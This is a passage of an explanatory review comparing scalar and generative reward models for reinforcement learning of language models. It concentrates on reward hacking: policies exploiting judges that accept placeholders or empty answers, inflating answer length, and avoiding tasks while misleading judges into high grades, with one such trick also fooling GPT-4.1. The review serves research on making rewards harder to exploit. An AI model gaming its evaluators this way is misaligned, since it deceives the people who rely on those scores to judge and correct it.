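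The same mechanism may have contributed to the failure in Salimi and colleagues' work. The average reward was close to zero for six passes through the data, so when the judge accepted a placeholder, almost no real ideas would have earned a reward alongside it. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation but still compares answers within a group. Lyu and colleagues estimate that without that division, an accepted answer's advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

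The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the entire gap. The researchers found a similar gap in advantage among problems from one source, but they didn't train policies on a single-source set.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, but conditions change once an exploit spreads. Suppose pattern A becomes so common that most answers in each group use it. The judge accepts about 61% of those answers, so pattern B, which it accepts 90% of the time, now scores above the group average. If the policy still writes B occasionally, training will start to favour it.

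This happened in several runs. In one, with nearly the same numbers as in the example, the policy exploited the first pattern at step 50 and the second at step 70. In another run with the same two patterns, the second disappeared from the policy's answers before it could become more common, and the first remained dominant. Across all the experiments, six runs had a second exploit, and in each the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. A static test may therefore be better at predicting which pattern a policy ends up exploiting than which it exploits first.

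Removing one flaw may also do little to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. When the rule blocked the pattern that had been exploited first, the policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. When the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which the policy had not been using, the policy exploited the same pattern as before.

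Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the remaining run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so writing the pattern would have earned the policy little extra reward.

### How far these results extend

The evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with reference answers. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Policies never exploited xVerify-0.5B-I, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Newer judges vary in how often they accept these patterns. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems, while the other accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

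It is least clear how a pattern becomes common enough to exploit. None of the three policies without planted patterns exploited a judge. Planting more examples of a pattern seemed to make exploitation more likely, but the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Yet the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment found its exploits without any being planted. It was larger, and it wrote 8,192 answers per step. By step 450 it had written about 3.7 million, 48 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, so even very rare patterns had many chances to earn reward. The exposure needed for exploitation probably differs at that scale, because each rewarded answer is a smaller part of a larger update.

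Policies may also learn to cheat from their fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, which found that a policy can return to cheating during reinforcement learning when about 1% of its earlier fine-tuning examples contained cheating.

### Whether exposure applies to scalar reward models

Lyu and colleagues tested only language models that accept or reject an answer, so any extension to scalar reward models is an inference. The basic logic should still hold. A scalar model has no false-positive rate, but the refined score has a natural equivalent:

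p · (m − μ) / s

where m is the average score that the reward model gives the pattern, μ is the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the scores can only be 0 or 1, this is approximately the formula for a judge that accepts or rejects.

By this measure, a common flaw that raises the score slightly can matter more than a rare one that raises it a lot. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and scores half a standard deviation above average gets 0.010, while one that appears in 0.1% of answers and scores three standard deviations above average gets 0.003.

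Exploitation might still develop differently with a scalar model, because it can reward small changes. A policy has to write a complete placeholder or empty answer before a generative judge can accept it. But some answers in every group are a little longer than others, so a scalar model that favours length can push the policy towards longer answers from the first step. This would fit the steady growth in length that Singhal and colleagues observed. The same would apply to a generative judge that grades on a fine scale, so how finely a model grades may matter more here than whether it writes text.

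Researchers could check this by planting patterns in a policy, calculating the score for each one, and then training the policy against a scalar reward model.

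## What happens when policies are trained against each kind

Only trained policies can show whether generative reward models are harder to exploit, and the published experiments each provide part of the answer.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected. The Bradley-Terry model scored each answer separately, while the generative models compared answers in pairs. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of a fixed competitor on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of 805 user prompts. To offset judges' preference for longer answers, AlpacaEval2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

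| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Bradley-Terry | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Short rationales, from people | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Short rationales, from QwQ-32B | 31.7 | 41.1 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, picks a winner | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, grades the strength | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

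The policy trained against the version of Think-RM that picks a winner beat the policy trained against the Bradley-Terry model by 14 points in raw win rate. Its answers were also 23% longer, and the lead shrank to 4 points after length control. Think-RM may have rewarded length for its own sake, or the policy may have added useful detail. Think-RM's instructions list "verbosity" as a criterion but don't specify whether more of it is better.

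Long reasoning brought no benefit after controlling for length, although it had raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 7 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF prompts were too easy for long reasoning to help. Think-RM agreed with the human labels on 65.0% of held-out pairs from that dataset, and a short-rationale judge agreed with them on 64.4%. Hong and colleagues don't report this figure for the Bradley-Terry model.

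The 4-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model is probably more than chance, since a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the training method changed along with the reward model. A scalar model can also be used in pairwise training, with the higher-scoring answer counted as the winner. Under Hong and colleagues' formula, four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. If only wins count, the advantages are −1.06, −0.35, 0.35 and 1.06, and they stay the same if the reward model overrates the best answer at 60. Counting wins might therefore have helped the Bradley-Terry model too, but Hong and colleagues did not try it.

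The experiment was also too short to reveal much reward hacking. With four answers per prompt, one pass through the data produces 12,000 answers, whereas the policy that broke Huang and colleagues' verifier had generated millions by the time it did so.

### Good rankings, weak scores

In August 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a team that includes several of GRAM's developers, reported in *RRC* that ordinary reinforcement learning makes little use of a generative model's skill at ranking answers. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model on the same 40,500 labelled examples from HelpSteer3, but only the generative model also learned from the annotators' written feedback. The generative model scored much higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

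They then used GRPO to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. The generative model's reward was the probability that it preferred the new answer to another answer from the same policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2 was 31.4% with the generative reward and 30.5% with the Bradley-Terry reward. With 8-billion-parameter models, the generative reward led by 2.6 points, but it gave slightly worse results on three of the other four benchmarks.

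Wang and colleagues blame the conversion of verdicts into scores. A useful reward should rank answers correctly and reflect how far apart they are in quality. When a judge reasons first, its reasoning usually determines the verdict before it writes the verdict token, so the token's probability is close to 0 or 1. In a generative model that grades single answers, the researchers found that 88% of these probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If five of eight answers beat the comparison answer, all five get nearly the same reward, and the policy learns little about which of them is best. The small differences between their rewards reflect the judge's confidence, which may have little to do with quality.

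Removing the judge's reasoning should spread out the probabilities, but it also takes away the judge's chance to check the answers. In the experiments, removing the reasoning made little difference to the policy.

The researchers' remedy is to ignore the probabilities and count wins. They tried two versions:

- **Competition within the group.** The judge compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt, and each answer earns 0.1 points per win.
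- **Competition with anchors.** Before training, a fixed reference policy writes eight answers to each prompt. Each new answer earns 0.1 points for every one of these anchors it beats.

In both versions the judge can vote several times on each comparison, and the vote counts also help resolve cycles. Suppose A beats B by eight votes to none, B beats C by seven to one, and C beats A by five to three. A program accepts the most decisive result first and discards any later result that would complete a cycle, so A ends up with two wins, B with one and C with none. Resolving cycles this way raised the win rate on AlpacaEval2 by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger.

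This table gives the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. The first three benchmarks test open-ended chat, and the last two test knowledge and mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
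| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaEval2, switching from a Bradley-Terry reward model to a generative one added 2.6 points, and changing only the method for converting the generative model's verdicts into rewards added another 3.6. The pattern was similar when the policy started from Qwen2.5-7B.

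Anchors may work slightly better than competition within the group because they give similar answers similar rewards. If a policy writes eight answers of about equal merit, a ranking still places one first and one last, and GRPO reinforces the difference. Against anchors, the eight would win about equally often. Wang and colleagues say instead that anchors help because they stay the same while the policy changes, so an answer of a given quality always earns about the same reward.

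Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the researchers gave the older method as many judgements as the new one, all against its usual single comparison answer. The older method's win rate on AlpacaEval2 was 32.8% with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. The new method reached 35.8% with anchors and 36.4% with competition within the group. But the new method compares each answer with seven or eight different opponents. Averaging the probabilities of beating eight different anchors would show whether the benefit comes from counting wins or from having more opponents.

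The experiments have the same gap as Think-RM's, because nobody converted the Bradley-Terry model's scores into wins. They also provide little evidence about reward hacking, because Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set. A later decline in quality would not appear in their results.

### What a reference answer contributes

The most direct claim about resistance to hacking comes from ByteDance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used PPO to train models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Different tasks had different sources of reward, and the researchers recorded how long test scores kept rising for each:

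| Source of reward | Test scores rose until |
|---|---|
| Verifier programs, such as one that runs code | the end of training |
| Generative model with a correct reference answer | about step 2,800 |
| Generative model with a reference chosen from the starting model's answers | about step 2,100 |

Shen and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry model alongside the last of these, but they give no separate result for a Bradley-Terry reward, so the listing doesn't show that it was easier to exploit than a generative model with a correct answer. As they describe the training, the policy learned only from the verifiers and the generative model, and the Bradley-Terry model was used to choose references. For tasks without a known correct answer, the starting model wrote several answers and the Bradley-Terry model picked the best one as the reference.

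Their generative model also differs from Think-RM. They trained it, like PairRM, to output a comparative score for two answers, and they do not mention any written reasoning. The experiment is therefore not evidence that reasoning protects a judge from exploitation.

The same generative model did better with correct answers than without them, so the difference must come from the answers or from the tasks. The experiment can't separate the two, because the tasks with correct answers were mostly mathematics and logic, while the others included creative writing and role-play. The paper also lists mathematics among the abilities that rose and then declined, but elsewhere says that mathematics scores improved throughout.

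The references probably mattered, though. Shen and colleagues collected five million new prompts and scored the policy's answers from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means as good as the reference. The answers to about 90% of the prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references, with hacking more frequent and severe at higher scores.

A correct reference makes such errors easier to notice. On a mathematics problem, no answer can be more correct than a correct reference, so a score far above 0.5 is suspicious. When the reference is only the answer the Bradley-Terry model scored highest, a high score could reflect real improvement. The Bradley-Terry model's mistakes can also carry over into training, because if it picks a poor answer as the reference, the policy can get a high reward for answers that are only slightly better.

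A judge can be exploited even when it has a correct reference. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests had one and still accepted empty answers.

In the first run on the enlarged set of prompts, overall test scores peaked near step 3,500 and then fell, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' work. Shen and colleagues then changed the prompts instead of the reward model. They kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, reasoning that a policy that can't yet beat the reference is probably not hacking the reward. With these prompts, the smaller model kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while a model trained on the original prompts levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results. When the researchers also trained on code and mathematics first, human ratings of the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

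### Gold rewards with and without written reasoning

No published experiment appears to have tracked a gold reward for policies trained equally hard against Bradley-Terry and generative models. Two studies from 2026 come close, but both compare generative judges that reason with ones that don't, and they reach opposite conclusions.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its grades. Some of these judges gave the grade immediately, while the others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. They then trained policies from three models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

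Policies trained against judges that didn't reason showed classic overoptimization. Most eventually earned the highest possible reward from their own judge while the gold reward fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and gave a higher peak gold reward, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With the judges that reasoned, the gold reward kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

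However, the policies had not become good assistants. The researchers read 100 answers from one of them, and all used the same strategy of avoiding the task and misleading the judge into giving a high grade. The strategy worked on the gold judge even after several changes to its instructions. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate creative writing benchmark. On that benchmark, the policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and scored higher than Gemini 2.5.

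The gold reward kept rising because the policy had found a weakness that the training judge and the gold judge shared. The training judge may have acquired it by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that imitation, the gold reward fell as it had with the judges that didn't reason. Yet the smaller of these judges agreed with the gold judge almost as well as its counterpart that had imitated the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A larger judge that wrote no reasoning but had a rubric for each prompt agreed even more closely (89.7), and policies exploited it too.

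Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that judges without reasoning usually produced better policies for creative writing. They trained a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives immediate verdicts, to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It trained on 21,000 pairs and was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with and without reasoning.

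The policies were trained with an online form of DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained to favour the winner. If the two verdicts conflicted, the pair was dropped. Each policy's score was how often the gold judge preferred its stories to others.

Judges that reasoned predicted the gold judge's verdicts more accurately at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that didn't reason led to policies with higher peak ratings. With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the peak was 961 without reasoning and 803 with it. The policy trained against the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460, slightly below the 542 of a policy trained against the same reasoning model before that model had been trained as a judge. In another test, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced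 better policies than the fully trained ones, which were more accurate.

The two studies reach different conclusions about reasoning, but in both, the more successful judges more closely resembled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons, and their successful judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives immediate verdicts, and their best judges were trained to do the same. When a judge shares an error with the gold judge, a policy can exploit that error without lowering its gold reward, so resemblance alone could explain either result. Raychev and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on the gold judge, and a small follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

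Both studies also varied the training method along with the reasoning. A more convincing test would include a Bradley-Terry model and take its gold reward from people or from programs that check the answer.

### What each kind costs to run

A Bradley-Terry model reads each answer once and writes nothing. The cost of a generative model depends on how many judgements it makes and how much it writes for each. This table shows the number of judgements per prompt, before any repeated votes:

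| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or grade each answer | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Compare with eight anchors | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

If a judge writes 1,000 tokens per comparison, as Think-RM did on familiar pairs, comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28,000 tokens per prompt. Hong and colleagues reduced the group from eight answers to four to save computation, and still used half of their 16 GPUs to run the judge.

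Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. They found that pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as grading one answer at a time, so they tried it only on a small scale. *IRPM (2026)* addresses this slowness by training generative models to grade answers one at a time.

Good engineering can make the difference in training time much smaller. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and let the policy continue training while the judges worked. On the same hardware, training took 8.2 hours with the Bradley-Terry model, 10.5 hours with the generative model's probabilities, 10.6 hours when counting wins against anchors, and 13.2 hours when counting wins within the group.

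Anchors were surprisingly faster, even though they required 64 comparisons per prompt instead of 28, possibly because the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it. Comparisons within the group have to wait for the other answers. None of these experiments tested an ensemble of Bradley-Terry models with the same computing time.

### What developers use

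Developers have used both kinds, often for different tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 relied on Bradley-Terry models. Shen and colleagues describe a ByteDance system that uses verifier programs where possible, such as for code, and a generative model for everything else. It also uses a Bradley-Terry model to choose the references for open-ended tasks.

Shen and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 used a generative model that checks answers against correct ones, and that DeepSeek-R1 used verifier programs for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They say both choices were made to resist reward hacking. A program that runs code against tests has no learned preferences for a policy to exploit, but it can contain mistakes, and the tests may miss some errors.

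Huang and colleagues found that verifier programs can reject correct answers. Verifiers also cannot determine whether a poem is good, so developers still need a learned reward model or human judgement for open-ended tasks.
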